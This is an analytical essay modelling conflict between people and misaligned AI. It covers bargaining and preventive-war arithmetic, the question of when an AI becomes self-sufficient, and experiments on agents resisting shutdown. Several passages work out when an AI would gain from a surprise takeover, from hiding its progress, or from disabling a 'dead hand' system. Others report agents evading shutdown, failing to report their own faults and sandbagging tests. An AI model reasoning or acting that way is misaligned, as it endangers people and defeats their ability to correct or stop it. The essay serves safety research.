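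An AI might also dislike conflict less than Fearon's model assumes. If it counted each unit that people ended up with as half a unit lost to itself, it would refuse any settlement that gave it less than about 67 units, instead of 60, because war would leave people with less. Clifton thinks an agent is unlikely to see conflict as no loss at all, but notes that training could encourage milder spite. If developers reward the AI that does best relative to its rivals, an AI can gain by harming a rival even if it loses something too.

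Once fighting begins, the sides may also fail to limit it. Countries have often kept wars limited by stopping at a coast, sparing civilians or leaving nuclear weapons unused. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious limits focal points. They work best when each side has something similar to lose. Goldstein points out that AIs might have no civilians or cities, and that their data centres might be inside our cities. He suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers. But an AI with copies elsewhere might not care much about losing a cluster, and an AI with its own territory could build the factories that would end its dependence on people.

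### When one side is growing stronger

Peace becomes harder to keep when one side expects the other to grow stronger. Suppose an AI and people are dividing 100 units, a war would take 10 units from each side, and both know that the AI's chance of winning will rise from 70 to 95 per cent. After that, the AI could expect 0.95 × 100 − 10, or 85 units, from a war, so it would leave people at most 15. But people can expect 0.30 × 100 − 10, or 20 units, from fighting now. They therefore have a reason to strike first, even though they will probably lose. If the AI foresees this, it may strike even earlier.

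Both would do better if the AI promised to leave people 25 units for good, but it would gain by breaking the promise once it was stronger. People would then expect to lose 5 units by fighting, so they would have to accept whatever it offered. This is a commitment problem, and it can cause a war even when both sides know exactly how strong the other is and will become.

Fearon complained that arguments for preventive war often overlook what the rising side could offer in the meantime. Suppose the 100 units arrive evenly over ten years. If the AI's rise is a year away, it could let people have all 10 units that arrive before then. They could get up to 14.5 more afterwards without giving the AI a reason to fight, so they might do better than the 20 they expect from war. If its rise is only a month away, the same offer is worth less than 1 unit, and people would get a total of about 16 at best.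 Concessions can therefore make up for a slow change in power better than a sudden one.

Goldstein expects AI's power to change quickly. More data and computing power tend to make AIs more capable, new abilities sometimes appear abruptly, and AIs can help to improve later AIs. He compares the danger of a preventive attack to the situation in 1981, when Israel attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. This danger would also give a growing AI a reason to hide its progress, making its strength harder for people to estimate.

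Some of the most important deals between people and AIs would change the balance of power. An AI that accepted a reliable off switch would be weaker as soon as people installed it, and could expect worse terms in the next negotiation. If a deal instead gave an AI the right to improve itself, the AI would become stronger, and people might soon be unable to enforce any agreed limits. Goldstein therefore recommends capping the growth of AI's abilities. A cap would remove much of the reason for preventive war, but only if people could enforce it on every company and country that would profit from breaking it.

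An AI can also be the side in decline. Suppose its makers plan to replace it next year, and its chance of winning a conflict will fall from 30 to 5 per cent. By the same arithmetic, it can expect 20 units from fighting now and at most 15 from a settlement later. A weak AI might therefore attack because it expects its prospects to get worse.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib think the law could give both sides a better choice. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that present law pushes people and AIs towards conflict. An AI is its owner's property, so the owner may delete it or change its goals, with the support of the courts and police. A company has a commercial reason to replace an AI whose goals only partly match its own. The company keeps the profit, while everyone else bears much of the risk that the AI will retaliate.

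In their model, each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. An attack by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The AI's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Whatever people do, the AI does better by attacking, and people are in the same position. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

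The conclusion depends on how much a surprise attack is worth. Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters, and acknowledge that other games are possible. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected peace in return. Today's AIs probably have far less to gain from an attack than the table assumes. The model is more useful for AIs that have a real chance of winning but could also lose.

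One possible remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted. In Salib and Goldstein's model, people choose whether to exploit the AI or leave it alone, and the AI chooses whether to obey or attack. If the right guarantees an obedient AI 1,500 units and leaves people 3,500, the AI prefers obeying to a war, which would get it 1,000. People prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000. But this works only if there is enough to share. If the total were 3,999 instead of 5,000, people couldn't give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. The right also leaves people with less than they would get by exploiting the AI freely, so the AI might expect them to withdraw the right later.

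Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. A court can enforce an ordinary sale, but not a promise not to destroy humanity, because no court would be left if the AI broke it. In an ordinary sale, an AI might supply a vaccine in return for computing time, then use the time for its own goal.

Without enforceable contracts, each trade is a round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains 3 units if both trade honestly, but a side that cheats an honest partner gains 5. If the victim can sue, cheating brings only 2 units, so both sides do better to trade honestly. A successful attack brings 5,000 units but ends the trading, and each side would gain more than that from 1,667 honest trades.

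This calculation ignores the chance that trade will stop. Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic when they write that if the sides valued later gains less, they would generally just need more trades. Suppose that after each trade there is a probability *h* that no more will follow. Each side can then expect a total of 3/*h* units, which exceeds 5,000 only if *h* is below 0.06 per cent. The yearly risk of a breakdown would have to stay below about 0.6 per cent with ten trades a year, but could be as high as 45 per cent with a thousand. The case for peace therefore depends on how much each year's trade is worth compared with what an attacker could seize.

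Peace also requires that neither side know when the trading will end. If an AI knew the date on which its robots would replace human workers, the remaining trades would at some point be worth less to it than attacking. People who foresaw this would have a reason to attack before then.

Even if trade is worth more than war, the sides could fight out of mistrust. An AI that expects people to attack gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking first and nothing by waiting, so each side has to believe that the other means to trade. Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs legal rights would help show them that people intend to cooperate. Many small deals could then build trust without either side risking everything on one promise.

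They support the argument with evidence about people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with one another have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, researchers gave Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, which made them more likely to vote for peace. But these studies concern groups of similar ability that still gain from one another, so they give less reason to expect peace once one side can cheaply replace what the other sells.

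### What could end the trade

People could sell an AI land or computers only once, and after that they would have to offer their work. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep that work worth buying, depending on what the AIs lack. They imagine an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it may hire people to look after its servers so that it can use every chip to find primes. If it is short of energy, people are competing with it for what it needs most, and it would do best to seize the power supply and let them "starve in the dark".

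They expect more powerful AIs to face fewer shortages of this kind, and suggest that an AI might end an energy shortage by helping to develop nuclear fusion. But it might also end the chip shortage by building more factories, which would give it less reason to hire people. Technical progress could therefore make people easier to keep alive but their work less valuable.

An AI could also use its earnings to buy weapons, influence or the computers it needs to become more capable. Salib and Goldstein reply that a war isn't worthwhile just because an AI could win it. If a war between equals would destroy a fifth of everything, each side could expect only 40 per cent of the original total. An AI could disregard such losses only if it were almost certain to win so quickly and easily that people had no time to destroy what it wanted.

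This is a good argument against assuming that an AI would attack as soon as it could win. But Shulman's comparison of cooperation with attack implies that an AI needn't be invulnerable for attack to be the better choice, and that the less people's future work is worth to it, the less it would need to gain by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein would let AIs keep their rights only if the AIs didn't use their wealth to become more dangerous. They would also deny AIs the right to improve themselves, the right to copy themselves without oversight, and broad rights to privacy. These limits would make a sudden change in power less likely, but almost any ambitious AI would have a reason to evade them. If people couldn't enforce the limits, trade would only partly remove the motive for preventive war. In the running example, even if the AI later left people the full 15 units, waiting would be better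 for them than fighting now only if they gained more than 5 units from trade.

Governments might also break their word by withdrawing the rights or confiscating what AIs had earned. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would lose from this, because it would end a profitable trade. Foreign companies can't vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless.

Salib and Goldstein also give a less encouraging historical example, the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the property of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism and used the money to find more victims. This damaged trade so badly that foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones, but the king and the nobility could do little to stop the Inquisition. It gained at the country's expense, a danger that Salib and Goldstein's model leaves out because it treats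 humanity as a single player. A company or a ministry might likewise profit from seizing an AI's property even if that made war more likely for everybody.

### Winning quickly to avoid a war

Fearon compares a settlement with an open war, but a powerful AI might also be able to win quickly by surprise, which, like a settlement, would avoid most of the losses of war. Suppose open war would still be worth 60 units to the AI, while a surprise attack would succeed 97 per cent of the time and lose it only 2 units. The surprise attack would be worth 95 units, so the AI would refuse any settlement that left people more than 5.

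An AI that wanted only to keep its losses from conflict low could reach the same decision. Suppose living alongside people would lead to an average of one war a century, in which the AI would lose 10 units. If it instead took control now, it would lose 2 units and prevent any such war, but it would lose another 100 if the attempt failed. Over the century, it would expect to lose less by taking control if the chance of failure was below 8 per cent.

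An AI that wants to avoid damaging conflict has the strongest reason for restraint when an attack would probably fail or destroy much of what the AI needs. Restraint is also more likely if people keep supplying things worth more than the AI could seize, if each side can judge the other's strength, and if neither expects a sudden change in power. But the same AI has reason to seek a quick victory when it can win by surprise with little loss, needs little from people, and expects them to threaten it later.

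People could make a surprise attack less attractive by arranging to do damage even after losing. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources an AI wanted if it took over, modelled on Russia's system for launching nuclear missiles after its leaders have died. If such a system destroyed 40 of the 100 units, a surprise attack would be worth about 56 to the AI, so it would do better to accept a settlement that left people as much as 43. But the AI would have a strong reason to find and disable the system before attacking, and a false alarm could destroy the resources when nobody had attacked.

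## How long an AI would depend on people and the biosphere

An AI's need for people would protect them only until it could do without them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, has proposed a milestone for that point. She calls AI *self-sufficient* if it has enough robots, factories and power stations to keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human died.

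In January 2026, Cotra described in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, what AIs would need to survive without people. Just to keep running, they would need robots to repair their buildings, chips and power grid. To multiply, they might at first rewrite their code to fit more copies on the same hardware. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

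Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency depends on what AIs actually run as well as what they could run. An AI that could manage every power station would not be self-sufficient if people still did the repairs and it had no robots to replace them. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AIs had the necessary abilities.

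### Ten years or fifty

Cotra wrote that AI might become self-sufficient within five years and was more likely than not to do so within ten. In 2026 she debated this forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robots and self-driving cars, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* for the magazine Asterisk. Lee put the chance at less than 10 per cent within twenty years. His median was fifty years, and he thought there was a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen. If the chance were the same each year, Cotra's ten-year forecast would imply at least 6.7 per cent a year and Lee's twenty-year forecast at most about 0.5 per cent.

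Once somebody has built a robot with all the physical abilities of a person, Lee expects it to take another ten to twenty years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair. He relies mainly on the record of earlier robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's wheeled robots were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon. They didn't require any major invention, so Lee suspects that repairs, the need for human help and thin profits have held them back. He also recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly about ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

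These are good reasons not to assume that a working prototype will spread quickly. They are weaker evidence about factories that make AI hardware, which don't need public acceptance, and about a period when AIs do much of the engineering.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about why current humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software. If she is right, an AI that learned to control them well would immediately have thousands of useful bodies. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands, and *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) supports him. A human hand can bend in roughly two dozen ways and has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands can bend in as many as 27 ways, and some robot fingertips contain thousands of sensors, but no robot hand matches the human combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. The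 robots' tiny sensors don't survive heavy use.

Newman thinks control may be just as difficult, because a robot has to plan how to tighten a bolt in a cramped space and react at once when something floppy shifts. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported in October 2026 that the most advanced robots can do complex tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail at anything outside their training data. One startup's robot nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, which it had never trained to do. Software does seem to be a serious obstacle, as Cotra says, and developers may not overcome it quickly.

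Lee's other objection is that robots wear out. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a robot that needed its elbow repaired at the factory every week would never pay for itself. Reflex Robotics wants its robots' joints to last for 20 million bends, according to Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Economist. A joint that bent ten times a minute, day and night, would bend that many times in just under four years.

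Batteries may be a smaller problem. *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* (Black, 2026) reports that the latest robot from the American company Agility Robotics gets 90 minutes of power from a nine-minute charge, enough for almost 22 hours of work a day. Early customers will pay $100,000 a year for each robot, or about $13 an hour if it works those hours every day. That would undercut many human workers, but only if the robot were as fast and seldom needed their help.

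### More robots, but not yet many jobs for them

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even of poor ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The number is rising. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives estimates for the first half of 2026 that range from 19,100 robots worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports a Chinese industry group's figure of over 40,000, but notes that the group did not disclose how it counted. Smart Analytics Global, which made the lowest estimate, put world shipments in the third quarter at 16,500. That was 347 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026).

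Cotra asked Lee whether we should extrapolate such a trend, as we do for solar panels and batteries, once everyone agrees the robots are good enough. The third-quarter figure equals 66,000 robots a year. If production doubled every year from that level, companies would build their 100-millionth robot in the eleventh year. If it quadrupled every year, slightly slower than the present rate, they would reach that total in the seventh.

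If each robot lasted only a year, companies would need just one more year of doubling to have 100 million at work. They would then have to build 100 million every year to maintain that number, compared with 10 million a year if robots lasted ten years. An AI civilisation with such short-lived robots would therefore spend much of its effort replacing them.

The growing number of humanoid robots supports Cotra's view better than the work they do. The Economist estimated that about 60 per cent of humanoids collect data, are used in research or entertain people. BMW says the humanoid it is testing in South Carolina is still slower than its human workers, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Ben Armstrong, who studies industry at MIT, said humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler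 machines can do many repetitive jobs. General Motors is trying robots with arms and hands but no legs.

Lee predicted roughly this. He expects companies to prefer cheap, specialised machines, with a person to bring them parts and repair them. Automation could then take over 95 to 99 per cent of most jobs and still leave people something essential to do.

### Chip plants, data centres and distant mines

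Lee shares Heninger's concern about the unwritten knowledge behind chipmaking. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know, for example, which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs to do this work because it is profitable, and that more intelligent AIs will be able to comb through the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

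Lee isn't sure automating the plants would be so profitable. He suspects their owners have already automated most routine tasks and people mainly fix the machines, so replacing the workers would save wages without producing many more chips. Cotra expects the larger gain to come from opening new plants. AI companies want more chips than they can get from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of them, and Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, noted that the United States lacks trained people to staff plants of its own. Cotra seems right about the incentive, because companies would pay most to put into software the knowledge that is hardest to move to another country. That doesn't show they will succeed in doing so.

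Data centres need far less attention than chip plants. Between 2018 and 2020, Microsoft ran more than 800 servers in a sealed cylinder on the sea floor off Orkney, where nobody could repair them. They failed at about one eighth the rate of similar servers on land. An AI could probably leave a well-designed data centre alone for a couple of years, but it would still need a chip industry to replace the servers.

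The last jobs left for people may be scattered around the world. Lee points out that if an AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do whatever the robots can't. Other people climb telephone poles or pull cables through crawl spaces. If 100,000 mines, ports, power stations and other essential sites each needed one person on hand at all times, which takes five people working in shifts, the AI would depend on 500,000 people, even if they spent most of the day waiting. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these jobs, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

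### Depending on fewer people

An AI might still need people's physical labour long after it stopped needing their judgement. Cotra describes a population of AIs that relies on unskilled human workers, who wear head cameras and take instructions from the AIs through earpieces. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

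Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people this would require. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did most of the work. Lee suggested tens of millions, then said he didn't know whether the number would be in the millions or the hundreds of millions. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the whole system and track how the number changes.

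Even Lee's figures would leave most people unprotected. If an AI needed 20 million workers, and each worker needed five other people to provide food, housing, teaching and care, the AI would have a reason to keep 120 million people alive, or about 1.5 per cent of humanity. It would not need to leave them free either. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take and keep control of the world while still depending on people for essential physical work.

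Workers who follow instructions from an earpiece would also have less bargaining power than today's experts. Engineers who alone know how to run a chip plant can refuse to work unless the AI meets their terms, but an AI that needs only manual labor can replace one worker with another. People could therefore lose much of their influence before robots could replace them. Cotra adds that once the number of people needed falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI trying to take over could rely on a small group of coerced or willing people.

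Self-sufficiency wouldn't remove an AI's reason to keep people all at once. In another 2026 post, Planned Obsolescence distinguishes three milestones in the automation of any industry:

- *adequacy*, when machines can produce something without human labour, however slowly;
- *parity*, when output would fall more without the AIs than without the people;
- *supremacy*, when output would rise if the people left, because working with them costs more than they contribute.

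A barely self-sufficient AI has reached adequacy in producing AI, but not supremacy. Suppose people and machines together make 100 million chips a year, and machines alone could make 5 million. An AI that got rid of people would survive but lose 95 per cent of its chip production. Its reason to keep them would weaken as that loss shrank, and would disappear at supremacy unless people were useful in some other way.

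Cotra expects AIs to reach adequacy in AI research within the next couple of years and supremacy about three years later. She thinks the resulting AIs could learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. There might then be only a short period in which an AI could survive without people but still gain a lot from them.

### Machines that grow

An AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra imagines superintelligent AIs in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratories to make small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She suggests that AIs might eventually run inside something like bacteria, which would multiply within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. An AI that achieved this would no longer need today's chip industry, so it could suddenly go from depending on millions of people to depending on a few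 laboratory workers, and then on nobody.

Lee accepts that enough intelligent AIs would probably find some way to replace people, but thinks the technology might take decades to develop. Engineers have built aircraft that surpass birds in some respects, yet nobody is close to building a machine that uses as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch.

Cotra makes a similar claim, that AIs would soon invent technologies such as molecular nanotechnology. Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* divides this claim into two parts. The first, which it finds quite plausible, is that AIs would far surpass human experts soon after automating all AI research. But much of that research takes place inside computers. To make a machine that grows, AIs would also have to experiment on real materials, and thinking faster wouldn't make a cell culture grow any faster. A sudden end to dependence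 is therefore hard to rule out, but its timing is hard to predict.

### What computers need from a living planet

Lovelock thought machines would need living things to keep the Earth cool. But Corey Powell (2019), in *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, explains that it will be about a billion years before the brightening Sun overwhelms life's ability to compensate. The Sun brightens by about 1 per cent every 100 million years, or one part in ten million every thousand years. Even an AI that planned a thousand years ahead could ignore so small a change. Lovelock told Powell that his cyborgs would think at least 10,000 times faster than we do, and so might not worry about a future that seemed unbelievably distant to them. This weakens his case for expecting them to protect the biosphere.

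An AI that did care could use mirrors, as Lovelock suggested. To offset a 1 per cent brighter Sun, it would need about 1.3 million square kilometres of mirror to block 1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If it spread the work over 100 million years, it would add about 13,000 square metres a year, less than two football pitches. Replacing old mirrors would eventually be a much larger task than adding new ones.

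Living things also affect the climate over much shorter periods. The world's plants contain about half as much carbon as the atmosphere, so if they all burned, carbon dioxide in the air would rise by about half. At the usual estimate of 3°C of warming for each doubling, the Earth would warm by nearly 2°C, and the loss of soils and ocean life would add more over the following centuries. Farmers would suffer badly, but an AI could handle the extra heat with better cooling.

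Data centres usually supply their servers with air at about 18 to 27°C, but the chips often run at 60 to 90°C, so engineers could still cool them if the outside air were at 47°C, the average temperature that Lovelock feared. People die within hours in fully humid air above about 35°C, because their sweat can't evaporate. An AI would still want to avoid the irreversible warming that Lovelock thought might follow, but it could keep running in heat that would kill most people.

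Computers don't need a living source of water either. Many data centres evaporate water to get rid of heat, and one that used 100 megawatts and relied on evaporation alone would need about 3.6 million litres a day. It could use sealed pipes and fans instead, but that would take more electricity. Chip plants need extremely pure water, but they purify it themselves, so they could use water from a dead river almost as easily as from a living one. Solar panels and nuclear reactors work without a biosphere, although a gas-fired power station needs oxygen to burn its fuel.

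People need oxygen and moisture, but both corrode metal contacts and circuit boards. Microsoft had filled its undersea cylinder with dry nitrogen. Its engineers suspected that the nitrogen and the absence of people to knock components loose helped explain the low failure rate. Powell writes that Lovelock expected AIs to eventually remake the planet to suit themselves, perhaps with deadly results for us. Corrosion alone would be a weak reason to do this, since filling a building with nitrogen is much easier than changing the atmosphere.

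Space has no damp air, and some orbits get almost constant sunlight. Google announced in November 2025 that it planned to launch two prototype satellites carrying its AI chips by early 2027. Cooling is harder in orbit, because a satellite has no air or water to carry heat away and must radiate it. A flat radiator at 60°C gives off about 1.25 kilowatts per square metre if both sides face dark space, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 0.8 square kilometres of radiator, as well as nearly 3 square kilometres of solar panels. An AI in orbit would depend much less on the Earth's climate, but it would still need factories on the ground to make its chips and rockets.

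Machines that are partly biological might need liquid water and moderate temperatures, but bacteria thrive in many places where people can't live. An AI therefore seems to need the biosphere mostly because it needs human workers, who have to breathe and eat.

### Signs to watch for, and reasons to wait

Cotra and Lee largely agree about what would change their forecasts. Both would look at the number of humanoid robots, what they can do, and how much they cost to buy and repair. Cotra would also like to see a graph of improvements in robot hands. She would expect AI to become self-sufficient later if general-purpose robot software stopped improving, or if machines didn't take over more of the work of making chips and electricity. Lee would take rapid progress in robotics with very few humanoids as a sign that people were keeping an essential role.

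Agility's new robots should provide an early test when they reach customers in the first half of 2027, because the company is now publicly listed and must report its results every quarter. McKinsey estimates that a humanoid must cost $20,000 to $50,000 to compete with human labour, but the materials alone for Agility's previous model cost $125,000. A humanoid that worked in an ordinary warehouse for a year without a human helper would be better evidence for Cotra's forecast than another 100,000 deliveries to laboratories and stage shows.

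A misaligned AI would have to forecast how long it will depend on people, because that affects when it should try to take control. Suppose it would have a 90 per cent chance of success once it was self-sufficient, but people have a 7 per cent chance each year of shutting it down first. If self-sufficiency is ten years away, the AI has about a 48 per cent chance of lasting that long, so waiting gives it a 44 per cent chance of success, much better than a 5 per cent chance if it tried today. If self-sufficiency is fifty years away, its chance of lasting is below 3 per cent, and it would do better to try now, as long as it kept alive the workers it needed. A long period of dependence could therefore make an AI take more care to keep people alive but also try to take control of them sooner.

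An AI that chose to wait would have reason to preserve peace and keep the power grid running, but also to stockpile chips and help automate mines and factories. Cotra suggests watching for steps towards self-sufficiency as signs of an attempted takeover, and warns that an AI might manipulate or coerce people into building what it needed, perhaps in secret. But such steps may be hard to distinguish from ordinary business, because AI companies already want to automate their suppliers.

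## What AI agents have done in experiments

No existing AI has a century of its own work to protect, so nobody can test the stability argument directly. Researchers have instead put language models in games and simulated jobs where the models can protect themselves, a shared resource or the peace, usually by giving something up. Most of these models work as *agents*, which means they choose moves or use software tools instead of only answering questions.

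An agent that resists being switched off may have reasoned that it can't finish its task otherwise. It may instead be imitating the human writing it learned from, in which people, animals and fictional robots usually try to stay alive. Or the resistance may come from training in which developers reward models for finishing tasks, obeying users, avoiding harm and being wary of suspicious requests. The resistance would be evidence for the stability argument or the classical view only if the first explanation is right.

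### Hunger and poison

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami put eight models into a version of Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple creatures search a grid for food. Each agent used energy every turn and died when it ran out. It could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The researchers told the agents these rules but gave them no goal. Where energy was plentiful, agents often shared it, and a population of GPT-4o mini agents grew exponentially.

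The harshest test put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and nothing to gather. Standing still used one unit a turn, so killing the other agent could roughly double the survivor's remaining life. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash each attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83 per cent of trials.

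Before attacking, some agents wrote that it might be their only way to survive, which looks like reasoning about means. But when the researchers added one sentence telling GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game, its attack rate fell to 17 per cent, even though attacking would have gained it just as much energy. Masumori and Ikegami took the drop as a sign that its usual aggression reflected a real survival instinct. It seems at least as likely that the model was playing whatever part the prompt suggested. The standard prompt listed each agent's age and descendants and asked for its "thoughts and feelings", which encourages a model to write as a living creature would.

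The experiment was also small. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, so there were probably six trials of each kind. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials with the usual wording and in one with the other. A gap that large would occur about 8 per cent of the time even if the wording made no difference.

In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it crossed a poison zone that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, but they got only about half as far as they did on the safe route, which suggests that the poison killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, walking into it didn't help them complete the task, and obedience explains their behaviour better than reasoning about means does.

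### Orders to stop

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether models resist shutdown. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would switch them off. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 found a way to continue between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then made the instructions even clearer and eliminated resistance in the three models it tested, even when it told them that a more capable system would replace them.

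The models had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept being switched off, and most obeyed the second once they knew it took priority. Getting around an obstacle to an assigned task is a simple kind of reasoning about means. But a maximiser that cared only about solving problems, like Omohundro's chess robot, would not have changed its behaviour because someone clarified which instruction took priority. These models seem to have cared about the task mainly because someone had assigned it.

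Reviewers report very different rates of resistance for Grok 4 under the strongest wording: 2 per cent in Thorstad and about 90 per cent in Chin's *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026). Schlatter and colleagues found that resistance also depended on where in the prompt the instruction appeared, which may explain part of the difference. A result that depends so much on the prompt is weak evidence of what the model would do elsewhere.

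A much larger test suggests that agents now rarely resist orders to stop during ordinary programming work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted such orders into recordings of agents at work and gave the recordings to seven models, which could check whether each order came from their real operator. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of work. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had a failure rate of 11.7 per cent on one set of tasks, while the rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent.

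Agents resisted least when the order to stop said that the requesting team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the work. In recordings of real developers' sessions, they disobeyed that message 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.7 per cent for a plain request to stop. A cancellation would remove an agent's reason to resist if it only wanted to finish the job, but not if it valued its own survival.

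Some resistance was caution about who was giving the order. In a smaller run in which the agents couldn't check whether the order was genuine, Fable 5's rate of resistance on one set of tasks rose from zero to 23 per cent, and Qwen's rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent. The researchers also hid false orders to stop in files that the agents had to read. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely disobeyed genuine orders, stopped for 26 of the 32 false ones, while Qwen stopped for none. Suspicion doesn't explain all the resistance, because 61 per cent of the disobedient responses in the developers' sessions came after the agent had confirmed that the order was genuine.

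Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never ordering a shutdown. They also tested only goals from the agents' instructions, and a goal acquired in training might be harder to override.

### Replacement, deletion and lost access

Agents behave much worse when researchers design the situation to tempt them. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to report its own mistake or hand its work to a replacement. In one, an agent in a hospital pharmacy finds that its dose checks are faulty and that reporting this will lead to its removal. The researchers counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse such an outcome as self-preservation.

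Fifteen models did this in 26 per cent of 6,944 episodes, ranging from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70 per cent of those cases, the person didn't get the outcome they needed. Often the agent had promised to take the required step but never did. Models from the same company could differ widely, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 61 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 among the lowest. Agents resisted most often, 69 per cent of the time, when the decision was about giving up access or computing power. Resisting such a decision is resource acquisition in Bostrom's sense, or at least a refusal to give resources back.

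These rates don't estimate what happens in ordinary use, because most scenarios combined several pressures. The agent typically faced permanent deletion, nobody would review its conduct, and the work would probably fail without it. The definition is also broad enough to include behavior that may be reasonable. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, often handed the decision back to the person.

Zhang and colleagues also changed one circumstance at a time. When the agent faced a restricted mode instead of deletion, it prevented the outcome in 12 per cent of episodes, down from 24. Mentions of its own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent, while mentions of its task stayed at 12. When the work was safe without the agent, mentions of the task fell by half and mentions of its own fate didn't change. The agent was therefore protecting its work in some cases and itself in others.

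In another comparison, agents taking a knowledge test deliberately answered wrongly in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would get them replaced and deleted, but in only 5 per cent when the score had no consequences. But agents also protected things other than themselves. A coding agent asked to delete its own memory resisted in 10 per cent of episodes, and in 54 per cent when the memory contained the only copy of a free clinic's notes. When an agent had to decide which services to keep in a cost cut, it protected an ordinary tool at least as often as it protected itself.

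The clinic's notes could be explained equally well by trained concern for people or, if the agent's task was to help patients, by reasoning about means. The result of the knowledge test is harder to explain by obedience. It fits an agent that treats its survival as useful, but also one that imitates the many stories in which a character hides its abilities to escape destruction.

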